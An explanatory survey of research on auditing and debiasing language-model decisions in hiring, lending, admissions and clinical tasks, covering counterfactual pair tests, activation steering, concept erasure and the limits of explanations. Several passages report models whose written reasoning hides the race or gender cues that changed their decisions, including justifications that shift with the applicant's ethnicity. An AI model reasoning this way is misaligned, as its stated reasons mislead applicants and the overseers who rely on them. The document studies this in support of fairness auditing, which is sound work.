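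### What the outside test found

The seven models all date from 2025: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, QwQ-32B from Alibaba, and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. The table lists the influences that passed the statistical test and that the models' reasoning mostly did not mention.

| Task | Applications | What raised the chance of acceptance | Size in percentage points |
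|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | Being a woman (5 models), names or affiliations associated with Black applicants (5), fluent Spanish (1) | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Loan approval | 2,500 | Being a woman (5), minority ethnicity or religion (2), error-free English (3), formal writing (2) | 1.5 to 6.0 |
| University admission | 1,500 | Being a woman (3), minority ethnicity (4) | 2.6 to 6.0 |

Every gender effect favoured women and every race effect favoured minority applicants, consistent with Gao, Jiang and Yan's findings for recent models. Karvonen and Marks had already found gender and race effects by hand on the same résumés. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have not tested this hypothesis. They used only one job description, for a software engineer, so the direction of the effects might differ for nurses or chief executives.

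In one loan application, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the application when the text described him as Caucasian and approved it when the text described him as African American. Its responses described the same income as suspicious in the first case and strong in the second. A single pair could differ by chance, but over 1,490 pairs the model's approval rate was 6.0 percentage points higher for minority applicants. When the decisions within a pair differed, only 1.7% of the responses cited ethnicity.

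An audit that tests only names would miss the effect of writing formality. Gemma 3 12B and 27B approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 points more often when the applicant wrote formally, with the same financial details. Frequent grammatical errors lowered approval by 2.1 to 4.8 points in three models. Neither formality nor grammar is a protected attribute, but errors in English could be a proxy for national origin. In hiring, a test on one model found no significant effect of formality, with a difference of 1.3 points in the opposite direction. Auditors should therefore search for such factors separately in each task.

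The 30% rule suits a study of undisclosed influences, but it can mislead a fairness auditor. In one hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than anything in the table, but the procedure dropped it because the chain of thought cited it in 79% of responses. The procedure produced no findings for Grok 4.1 Fast on university admission because the model openly discusses applicants' backgrounds. One response inferred from a name that the applicant probably belonged to a minority and counted this in her favour. Race can affect a decision even when the model discloses using it, so an auditor should test protected attributes even if the reasoning mentions them, and report separately whether the model disclosed using them.

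Arcuschin and colleagues tested the procedure by giving Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour certain applicants. The procedure found 34 of the 40 biases and always identified their direction correctly. It missed the other six because the model that checks the reasoning wrongly classified it as citing the concept. In five runs of the loan audit on Gemma 3 12B, the procedure found a gender effect every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice, so a single run with no finding is weak evidence that a model is fair.

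The effect sizes are also less certain than one would expect from the p-values. Of the 52 effects, 17 have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, even though each passed a stricter test. This is probably because the method used to calculate the intervals is meant for two separate groups and ignores the pairing. In the worked example, if the interview rates were 40% and 37%, an interval for separate groups would run from about −1 to 7 percentage points, while a paired interval would run from about 1 to 5.

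Arcuschin and colleagues describe the effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict rules suppress borderline results. Those rules reduce the number of findings, but keeping only results that pass a high threshold tends to exaggerate their size. When the researchers rewrote the pairs for nine concepts on Gemma 3 12B, the estimates varied by about 0.6 points on average, and the estimates for one gender effect were 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. An auditor who plans to publish a figure should measure it again on new applications.

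### Steering the attribute inside the model

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) changed the model's activations rather than the application. To find a gender direction, they ran each model on sentences ChatGPT had written to reflect gender stereotypes. They weighted each sentence's activation by how strongly the model leaned towards "female" or "male", then took the difference between the two groups. For the race direction, they used texts in African American English and White Mainstream English.

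They then removed any mention of the attribute from the test applications, or replaced it with a neutral term, and steered each activation h:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, where ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂.

Here v̂ is the direction scaled to length one, v is the same direction scaled to the range of the model's own responses, and h₀ is the average activation for neutral sentences. Subtracting ρv̂ moves the activation to a neutral point. The value of λ then runs from −1 (towards "male") to 1 (towards "female") in steps of 0.2.

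With the toy activation (2, 1) and direction (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2. If neutral sentences score 0.5 on average, ρ is 1.5 and the neutral point is (1.1, −0.2). If v and v̂ are equal, λ = 1 gives (1.7, 0.6) and λ = −1 gives (0.5, −1.0).

The slope of the model's output against λ measures sensitivity. If the predicted chance of bad credit is 42% at λ = −1, 40% at 0 and 38% at 1, the slope is −2 percentage points per unit of λ. The auditor has to decide how close to zero the slope must be for the model to pass the audit.

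Cyberey and colleagues applied the method to four tasks:

- In the judicial task, the model decides whether to convict a defendant, and in a second version whether to impose the death penalty. The only evidence is something the defendant said, written in one of the two dialects.
- In the credit task, it rates 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks.
- In the admissions task, it decides on university applicants from their grades, activities and recommendation letters.
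- In the medical task, it answers exam questions about patients.

The tests covered general models with seven or eight billion parameters and versions specialised for law, finance and medicine. For admissions and medicine, both the steering test and the ordinary external test found differences of less than one point for most models, so steering doesn't find bias everywhere. For credit and criminal cases, steering often showed a dependence on the protected attribute that the ordinary test had missed or found to be small.

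### Why steering found more

For the credit task, the outside test stated the applicant's gender in the profile. Text can convey gender in many other ways, and developers may have trained their models to ignore explicit statements of it. The gender direction also captures cues that the model associates with women or men.

To check this explanation, Cyberey and colleagues left the stated gender out of the text and gave each applicant a first name. They used US birth records to measure how often parents give each name to girls. The table shows the change in bad-credit predictions. A negative number means the model rated women as bad risks less often.

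| Model | Stated gender (points) | Names used almost entirely by one sex (points) | Steering, with directions from two datasets (points per unit of λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 and −4.8 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 and −0.9 |
| Finance version of Llama 3 | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 and −2.2 |

For the finance model, using names instead of stating the gender reversed the sign of the result measured from outside the model, so that it agreed with steering. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed a gap of about one to two points by every method. These results are good evidence that stating the gender understated the dependence for some models, and that steering had found an effect that real applications could trigger.

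But the size of the name effect depends heavily on the choice of names. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap shrank from 4.3 points to 1.3 when the set included all names at least about 90% female or male, rather than only the most extreme ones. The added names are still clearly gendered, so the most extreme names may also differ in something else, such as the age or ethnicity they suggest.

The criminal cases are harder to interpret. When the defendant's dialect signalled race, conviction rates for the two groups differed by less than three points. When the prompt stated the speaker's race, all four models convicted black speakers less often than white speakers, by 6 to 15 points. But steering towards the black end of the race direction made all four convict more often, by 2 to 20 points per unit of λ. For three of the four models, the outside test with stated race showed a larger effect than one unit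 of steering.

Cyberey and colleagues note that the models often associated a sentence with a different group from the one in its label. A direction built from dialects may also carry informality, which affected loan decisions in Arcuschin and colleagues' audit. A second race direction, built from texts that people wrote about their own or another racial identity, gave slopes with the same signs for conviction. For the legal model Saul-7B, however, the slope fell from 19.7 to 4.6, which Cyberey and colleagues attribute to the choice of layer and the scaling. The sign of a steering result is therefore more trustworthy than its size, and an auditor should not read a slope of 20 as a 20-point gap between black and white defendants.

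### Whether steering creates inputs that never occur

Steering may produce an activation that no real application could. An auditor would then learn little from the response about how the model treats actual applicants.

Cyberey and colleagues limit this risk by scaling the direction to the range they observed on real sentences. They also tested whether steering disturbs the way the model uses other information. For this they used the first-order Sobol index, the share of the variation in a model's output that one input accounts for:

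S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y).

In the credit task, Llama-3.1-8B's index for credit history was 0.33 before any change and 0.34 under steering. Across the five most important inputs for each model, steering changed the index by at most 0.01, while stating the gender changed it by up to 0.02 and adding names by up to 0.07. Steering was less precise in the admissions task, where Ministral-8B's index for grades fell from 0.63 to about 0.59.

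This addresses the concern that steering scrambles the rest of the application, but it doesn't show that the steered activations are realistic. If steering raised every applicant's score by the same unrealistic amount, the indices wouldn't change. The method also changes the activation at every word, including the loan amount, where changing the applicant's name might have little effect. The scale comes from sentences about gender or texts in dialect, so it may be wrong for loan profiles, as Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge.

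The name experiment is the best reply to the objection because it uses text a lender could receive, but it covers only one attribute in one task. An auditor can also measure how far real applications vary along the direction and keep λ within that range. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much the output changes under any push of that size.

### Scoring associations without testing decisions

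Some methods stay entirely inside the model and do not look at decisions. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, introduced one called BiasLens. It steers a model towards a concept such as "doctor" and records how the latents of an SAE change. The list of changes represents the concept. After doing the same for "male" and "female", it computes

bias = |cos(doctor, male) − cos(doctor, female)|,

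where cos is the cosine similarity of two lists. If "doctor" has a cosine of 0.6 with "male" and 0.5 with "female", the score is 0.1.

The method needs only short generated sentences about each concept, not labelled test applications, so an auditor can screen many concepts quickly. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, "surgery" had a larger score for public versus private insurance than for gender, race or income. But an auditor can't tell from the score which group the model favours, or whether it would recommend surgery to one patient and not another.

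There is little evidence that these scores predict behaviour. For six concepts in reviews, such as food and service, the BiasLens ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from one standard test of the model's outputs on both Gemma models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation ranged from 1.0 to −0.94 depending on the test. With only six concepts, a few changes in rank can change the correlation a lot. An auditor could use BiasLens to choose which concepts to test, but would still need to test the model's decisions.

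### When to use both tests

An outside test gives the most direct evidence because it shows that a change in the application changed the decision. It can still miss a concept that nobody proposed, an attribute that shows only through many weak cues, or a small effect. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that, with the usual numbers of pairs and the corrected threshold, their test reliably detects effects of about 4 to 5 percentage points or more. It would often miss a gap of 2 points, which would amount to 2,000 decisions across 100,000 applications.

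Steering tests some of the weak cues together, but the auditor needs the model's weights and must know in advance which attribute to test. The result does not identify which words in an application matter. A single slope can also miss a dependence. If a screener's interview rate were 40% at both ends of the gender direction and 50% in the middle, the slope would be zero. An auditor should look at the whole curve, and at individual applications as well as the average.

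If well-made pairs already show that a decision depends on race or gender, steering adds little. It is most useful when testing with pairs finds nothing, the attribute has many proxies and the auditor can obtain the weights. A clear slope then gives the auditor a reason to write new pairs with stronger cues, such as different names, clubs or colleges. If those pairs flip decisions, the auditor has evidence about real applications. If they don't, the auditor can report that the output responds to the model's internal representation of the attribute, but not that the screener treats applicants differently.

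### Reducing the number of queries

An outside auditor may have to pay for every decision or work within a query limit. Choosing carefully which texts to send can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) found this in *Audit Me If You Can* for a different measure of fairness, the gap between two groups in how accurately a model ranks their texts. Within each group, ranking accuracy is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The auditor needs the correct answers and group labels, but no edited pairs.

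The method first queries the model on a small, balanced sample. It then trains two small language models to reproduce the scores collected so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two. Next, the method queries the tested model on the texts where the small models disagree most, and it repeats the process until the range between the two gaps is narrow enough.

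| Task | Tolerated error | Active sampling | Ordinary balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.02 | 144 queries | 5,956 queries |
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Identifying occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Identifying occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving came from a toxicity detector in which Hartmann and colleagues planted a gap of about 0.14. The test on biographies was closer to a real audit because it used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and nobody had planted a gap. In that test, active sampling did worse than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries. The true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so even an estimate of zero would have been within the looser tolerance of 0.05.

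Retraining the small models after each batch also takes a lot of computing time, which may cancel the saving if queries are cheap. Hartmann and colleagues expect the approach to work for other measures of fairness, but they did not test it on counterfactual pairs.

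## Removing a protected attribute from a model's internal representation

If an audit shows that the résumé screener's decisions depend on gender, its developer can try to remove gender from the activations so that later layers cannot use it. Researchers call this concept erasure. It requires access to the model's weights, and the developer has to check afterwards that the model still performs its task.

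### From repeated projection to a single formula

Ablating one direction seldom removes a concept, because other directions also encode it. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and removes the direction the classifier used. It repeats these steps with a new classifier on what is left until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

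The first test of INLP used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. A linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly before INLP, but with 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions chosen by people, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left it at 80.7%. So the embeddings encoded gender in ways people had not thought of. A small neural network, which is not limited to linear boundaries, could still recover gender with 85% accuracy after all 35 rounds.

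Each round of INLP also deletes other information that lies along the direction it removes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) showed that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' average embeddings, hides the attribute from linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of INLP and changes the embeddings of other words less.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a linear classifier can learn nothing about a protected attribute from a model's activations if and only if every group has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals the score it would give that group's average activation. If the average activations match, every group therefore gets the same average score, and under any standard training loss the classifier can't do better than giving everyone the same score.

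LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two groups, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [w · (x − m)]d.

Here d is the difference between the groups' averages, m is the overall average, and w is Σ⁻¹d divided by d · Σ⁻¹d, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and the average activations are (7, 4) for women and (1, 0) for men. The two activations are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 10 and 5. Then d = (6, 4), m = (4, 2) and w = (0.06, 0.16). For the women's average, w · (x − m) is 0.5, so the formula subtracts 0.5d, or (3, 2), and gives (4, 2). The men's average also moves to (4, 2).

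LEACE's single formula did much less damage than INLP. It deleted 17 dimensions from BERT's activations to remove part-of-speech information, while INLP deleted 360. Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to every layer of larger language models, one layer after another, since each edit changes what the next layer receives. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A cruder method raised it to 3.24, so an auditor who used that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

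### Limits of linear erasure

A classifier can sometimes recover an attribute even when the groups have equal averages. If all the men score 0 on some direction and the women score −2 or 2 equally often, both groups average zero, but the rule "far from zero means a woman" is always right. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they could in principle apply such a rule. Several methods aim to block nonlinear classifiers, but *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that a suitable classifier can still partly recover attributes after earlier methods have been applied. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a nonlinear method with guarantees, but these depend on conditions about the whole population, and a developer has only a sample of it.

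He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the attribute is correlated with the task, an eraser that equalises the groups' averages must either delete the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute readable among people with the same task label. Suppose a model sorts biographies into nurses and surgeons, with a score of 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons. If 80 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men are nurses, the women average 0.8 and the men 0.2. The eraser can delete the score, but then the model can't tell nurses from surgeons. It can instead subtract 0.6 from every woman's score, so that both groups average 0.2. Female nurses then score 0.4 and male nurses score 1, so anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell their gender from the score.

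Ravfogel and colleagues found that INLP lowered accuracy in classifying the sentiment of tweets much more when dialect was correlated with sentiment. Accuracy fell from 76% to 75% when writers of African American English wrote half of the happy tweets, but from 84% to 67% when they wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones.

He and colleagues propose equalising the averages separately within each task group, for example among nurses and then among surgeons. On chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, the method recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost. They tested the method only on images.

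### Affine editing

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a simpler edit on current language models. LEACE works best with a label for each activation, and nobody has labelled every word of a résumé by gender. Karvonen and Marks instead took synthetic texts about people of different races and genders, and averaged each group's activations over all the words. They then applied

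v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

where u is a direction of length one and b is a neutral value, halfway between the two groups' average scores. The formula moves every activation to the neutral value on that direction and leaves the rest alone. Mathematicians call a transformation of this kind affine because it combines a linear map with a fixed shift.

To find u, they divided each number in the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation of the corresponding number in the activation, then scaled the result to length one. In the example above, dividing (6, 4) by (10, 5) gives (0.6, 0.8), which already has length one. The women's average scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.4 and the men's scores 0.6, so the neutral value is 4. An activation of (5, 5) scores 7, which is 3 too high. The edit subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, 2.6), which scores 4.

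Setting the score to zero would have moved the same activation to (0.8, −0.6), much further from where it started. In early trials, Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing the directions stopped Google's Gemma 3 models from giving valid answers.

The edit lacks LEACE's guarantee. In the example, the two averages end up at (4.96, 1.28) and (3.04, 2.72), so a probe could still tell women from men. Evidence for affine editing therefore has to come from its effect on the model's decisions.

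### Hiring decisions with realistic context

Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from the IT sector, changing only the names and pronouns. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination. With a simple prompt, these instructions seemed to work, and the race and gender gaps were about 2 percentage points or less. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

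The gaps grew to as much as 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. When the prompt described Meta's culture and asked for a yes/no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but adding the instruction to be selective brought it back. Deleting the Meta careers page's language about diversity from the prompt left gaps of similar size.

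Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's identity. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams, citing 20 years' experience, and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

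They applied the affine edit to four open models, at every layer and word. The edit brought all the gaps below 2.5 points, and most below 1. The table shows its effect on scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | −6.8 |
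| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | −0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | +3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | +13.5 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but this seems unlikely for Gemma 3 12B. Closing a 12-point race gap entirely by accepting more White candidates would raise the overall acceptance rate by only 6 points, less than the observed increase, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient. An employer would have to reset the threshold after applying the edit.

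The edit also worked on a proxy for race. In another test, the résumés had no names but listed membership of an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the historically Black colleges, and the edit reduced this gap even though its directions came from texts in which names signalled race. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college, since editing a race direction should not have changed an effect of prestige or location alone.

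### Race latents in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace tried to remove race with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). After relabelling the latents on hospital discharge summaries, they trained a probe on the latents of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to predict whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive latent responded to "African American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension. It also responded to incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine use. They found a similar latent in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

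When models were asked whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, raising this latent increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 points in the 9B model. Raising a latent for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the first latent responds to violence as well as to race, so raising it may have suggested violence to the model directly.

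Ahsan and Wallace first tested removal by asking the models to invent short case histories of patients with a given condition. They compared ablating the latent with adding an instruction to avoid stereotyped demographics.

| Condition | Model | Black patients before | With the instruction | With the latent ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
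| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation worked better than the instruction each time. In the harder tests, the models had to say whether a real hospital note showed a risk of one of these three conditions, or whether a patient in a detailed medical scenario should receive pain medication. Each case came in two versions, one stating that the patient was Black and one that the patient was white. The pain cases also gave the patient a name associated with the stated race. Ahsan and Wallace subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes" and found that the result differed significantly by race in all five combinations of task and model.

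The researchers ablated (set to zero) seven race-related latents in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model, following earlier work on removing shortcuts. This changed the yes-minus-no score by between 0.01% and 2.9%, but the race gap can change by a larger percentage than the scores themselves. If ablation lowered a Black patient's score from 5.00 to 4.86 and a white patient's from 4.49 to 4.40, each score would change by less than 3%, but the gap would shrink by about a tenth, from 0.51 to 0.46. The actual gap fell from 0.51 to 0.46 for uterine fibroids and from 0.18 to 0.15 for gestational hypertension. Ablation had no effect on the gap in the other three cases. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five cases, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and pushed the model towards "yes" for white patients.

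### A race subspace that depends on the prompt

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked small models to decide on fictional university and job applicants whose names suggested one of four races. Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian names, and telling it not to discriminate either worsened this bias or led it to reject everyone.

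They then searched for a subspace, a set of directions taken together, that represented race. They trained it so that copying its contents from one applicant's activation to another's would change the decision as swapping the names did. For Gemma, the best subspace had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. At the best layer for admissions, copying the contents gave the same decision as swapping the names 85% of the time.

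The bias scale runs from 0, where race never changes a decision, to 50, where every profile succeeds under two races and fails under the other two. Replacing the contents of the subspace with their average across applicants lowered Gemma's bias from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring. Deleting the contents lowered bias further in admissions, to 2.60, but made the model reject everyone in hiring. As with Gemma 3, moving activations to a typical value was safer than moving them to zero.

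The subspace learned on admissions also worked for hiring, where it cut the bias from 7.28 to 2.67. It failed when Nguyen and Tan rewrote the admissions profile as a bulleted list, and the average acceptance rate fell from about 41% to 4%. The list version also gave the university's acceptance rate as 20% instead of 1%, so the layout may not be the only cause. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, bias fell from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the whole activation did almost as well (5.05), so the subspace contributed little. Results were even weaker for LLaMA 3.2 3B.

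Karvonen and Marks knew of this problem, and took their directions from synthetic texts partly to test whether an edit would transfer to real résumés. The edit transferred across several companies and prompts. Their models were larger, and they removed only one direction per attribute, which leaves less room to fit the details of one prompt than removing 500 dimensions does. An edit still needs to be tested on each new prompt, because it may not transfer.

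### Why editing worked for hiring and not for clinical notes

The number of layers edited is unlikely to be the main reason for the different results. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and Ahsan and Wallace edited one, but when Ahsan and Wallace also tried ablating race latents in five consecutive layers, the largest change only went from 2.9% to 3.0%. Nguyen and Tan removed over half of the bias in admissions by editing a single layer at the last word of the prompt. However, Ahsan and Wallace's five layers began at the middle of the model, and race may already have influenced other parts of the activations by then.

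There is better evidence that editing along a direction removes more of an attribute than ablating latents does. Ablating a latent only has an effect at words where that latent is active, while an edit along a direction applies at every word. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that steering a model along a race direction changed its mortgage decisions, but a search through SAE latents found none related to race. The paper suggests that the model's representation of race is spread across many latents.

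Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two kinds of edit more directly. Their method, select-and-project, uses an SAE only to find the attribute. It selects the latents whose values differ most between groups, combines their encoder directions into one, and removes that direction from the original activation. In a test on image search results, with the same latents selected for both edits, ablation reduced gender imbalance from 0.114 to 0.061 and projection reduced it to 0.035 (lower is better). Projection also did less harm to the worst-served group in a hair colour task. A gentler version kept that group's performance almost unchanged, with an imbalance of 0.079. These results come from image embeddings, so they support the explanation for language models only indirectly.

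Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is more entangled with clinical facts in realistic tasks. Their main latent responds to gestational hypertension as well as to race, so ablating it may remove medical information. The proof by He and colleagues shows that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable for linear erasure when the attribute and the task are correlated. The hiring study avoided much of it by design, because the names it changed carried no information about qualifications. In real hiring, race and gender may be correlated with information relevant to the decision. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction for expertise that influences hiring decisions, and found that candidates' scores on it differed by race and gender even where the decisions did not directly show a difference. An edit that removed everything correlated with gender would change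 those scores too.

Entanglement alone doesn't explain the clinical result. The two versions of each case differed only in the stated race and, in the pain cases, the patient's name, so the whole gap came from those words, and most of it must have bypassed the ablated latents. Building a race direction from paired texts and applying the affine edit to the same hospital notes would separate the explanations. Until someone runs this test, the choice of latents over directions seems the more likely cause, with entanglement plausibly contributing.

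### Instructions and deleted names

Studies from 2026 support parts of Karvonen and Marks's account of the bias but do not repeat the affine edit. Gao and colleagues found bias in the same direction in recent models, but the gaps were smaller, at most about 3 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that models favoured women in a Japanese corporate setting, where one might expect the opposite. Instructing the models to ignore gender failed in all five, while deleting the candidate's name removed nearly all of the effect.

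Deleting names is much easier than editing activations, and an employer can do it without access to the model, so it should be tried first. But other details can still reveal gender and ethnicity. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), language models predicted both from anonymised résumés. Removing the languages an applicant spoke made ethnicity harder to predict, and removing hobbies and activities did the same for gender. An employer can't delete every such detail, since a job may require a second language. Affine editing is most useful in these cases, because it leaves the language in the résumé and, if it works as it did for colleges, removes much of what the model infers from it about race.

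### Ignoring an attribute and being fair

Hardt and colleagues rejected fairness through unawareness, which tries to achieve fairness by hiding the protected attribute. Their objection applies to activations as well as to text. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally able, and 10 of the men and 30 of the women have an employment gap. A screener that ignores gender and interviews everyone without a gap will interview 90% of the men and 70% of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.78, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

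Whether erasure also removes information about employment gaps depends on the texts used to find the direction. Erasing a direction built from texts that differ only in the name should leave that information intact, so the unequal rates would remain. If a developer fits LEACE to real résumés, the eraser will also remove some of the information about employment gaps, because the gaps are correlated with gender. It would also remove some of the information about any legitimate qualification that more men or more women have.

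LEACE imposes a form of demographic parity because it forces any linear score to have the same average in both groups. When the groups differ in their share of qualified people, this rules out even a perfectly accurate linear score. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not generally produce equal error rates, and warn that it doesn't ensure demographic parity either.

Erasing gender from a model's embeddings can make its predictions fairer, but retraining the model afterwards can reverse much of the improvement. Belrose and colleagues measured how much more often a BERT classifier correctly identified people's professions for one gender than for the other. Erasing gender from the embeddings reduced the typical difference from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. When they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy recovered slightly,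 but the difference rose to 0.158, even though no linear classifier could learn gender from those embeddings. Developers who retrain any part of a model after erasure therefore need to measure fairness again.

The protected attribute is also sometimes relevant to the task. Ahsan and Wallace wanted to stop models from using race where it had no bearing on the question, but not to remove it completely, because a clinical model that ignores everything associated with race may also ignore facts that matter to a patient's care. *GGSS* (2026), which presents a steering method for models that handle images and text, warns that "reduced benchmark bias is not fairness" and notes that strong steering can go from reducing bias to removing the attribute altogether.

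A developer who removes race from a résumé screener's internal representation can test the edit with pairs of résumés that differ only in name or college. If both résumés in each pair get the same decision, the developer has evidence that the screener no longer treats those applicants differently because of race. This test doesn't show whether enough qualified people from each group get interviews. To find that out, the developer has to compare selection and error rates on real applicants. If those rates are still unequal because of employment gaps, the employer has to decide whether a gap is a good reason to reject someone.

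## What an explanation can and cannot show about fairness

An employer has to know that its screener rejects people for employment gaps before deciding whether a gap is a good reason to reject someone. An explanation can provide this information, usually by highlighting the words in a résumé that counted for or against the applicant and giving each word a weight. But auditors may also want an explanation to prove that the screener is fair, or to help a recruiter correct the screener when it isn't.

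### Seven claims and the objections to them

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) sorts researchers' claims about what explanations do for fairness into seven kinds. The survey covers 175 papers and began with a search in September 2022.

| Explanations are said to... | Main objection |
|---|---|
| help achieve fairness in general | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and a fully transparent model can still be unfair |
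| let people report whether a model is fair | The weight on a protected attribute does not determine the rates for each group |
| reveal where unfairness comes from | The answer depends on how the researcher defines discrimination and which causal links they assume |
| let developers reduce unfairness | Removing patterns specific to one group can make the model worse for that group |
| help people judge whether a model is fair | An auditor concerned with outcomes can measure them directly |
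| make people see a model as fairer | People may come to trust an unfair model |
| let people apply their own idea of fairness | Common explanations do not show which decisions to overrule |

A low weight on gender doesn't guarantee demographic parity, though some of the papers assumed it does. Fairness through unawareness rests on the same mistake, because other features, such as employment gaps, can still produce unequal rates. A high weight on gender doesn't prove unfairness either. In an example from Deck and colleagues, applicants with money can pay for training and retake an admission test, so the same score may predict different college results for different groups. A model that uses group membership can adjust for this.

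Deck and colleagues accept that explanations can help people consider whether a feature is a legitimate basis for a decision. People still have to supply the moral reasons. Companies can also make explanations misleading, so an auditor should not rely on an explanation that only the company can check.

### From one decision to a pattern

Most explanations of language models are local, meaning they cover one decision at a time. LIME, a popular method for producing them, deletes different sets of words from a text, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results (Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2022, *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*).

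With a local method, the auditor has to choose which decisions to explain, and this is hard without already suspecting a particular bias. If the screener penalises résumés that mention a women's organisation, and 1 résumé in 100 does, an auditor who reads explanations for 20 random résumés has an 82% chance of seeing none that mention one.

Even when an explanation happens to reveal a bias, it is hard to generalise from it. If one explanation puts a negative weight on "women's chess club", the screener may penalise all women's organisations, all chess clubs, or only this phrase next to certain other words. Balkır and colleagues want better methods for combining local explanations into general ones, and mention concept-based methods such as CausaLM as a way to get broader findings.

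Some biases don't appear in the words an explanation highlights. Balkır and colleagues give the example of a training method that protects privacy but reduces accuracy more for underrepresented groups. Other biases are visible but look reasonable. A hate speech detector might flag a post because it contains a slur, and a reader may accept that reason without knowing that members of the insulted group use the word among themselves.

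In 2022, Balkır and colleagues searched a large archive of language-processing papers and found only a handful that used explanation methods to investigate social bias. Most of these papers explained a few examples for illustration, and the usual subject was hate speech.

### Equal rates from unequal rules

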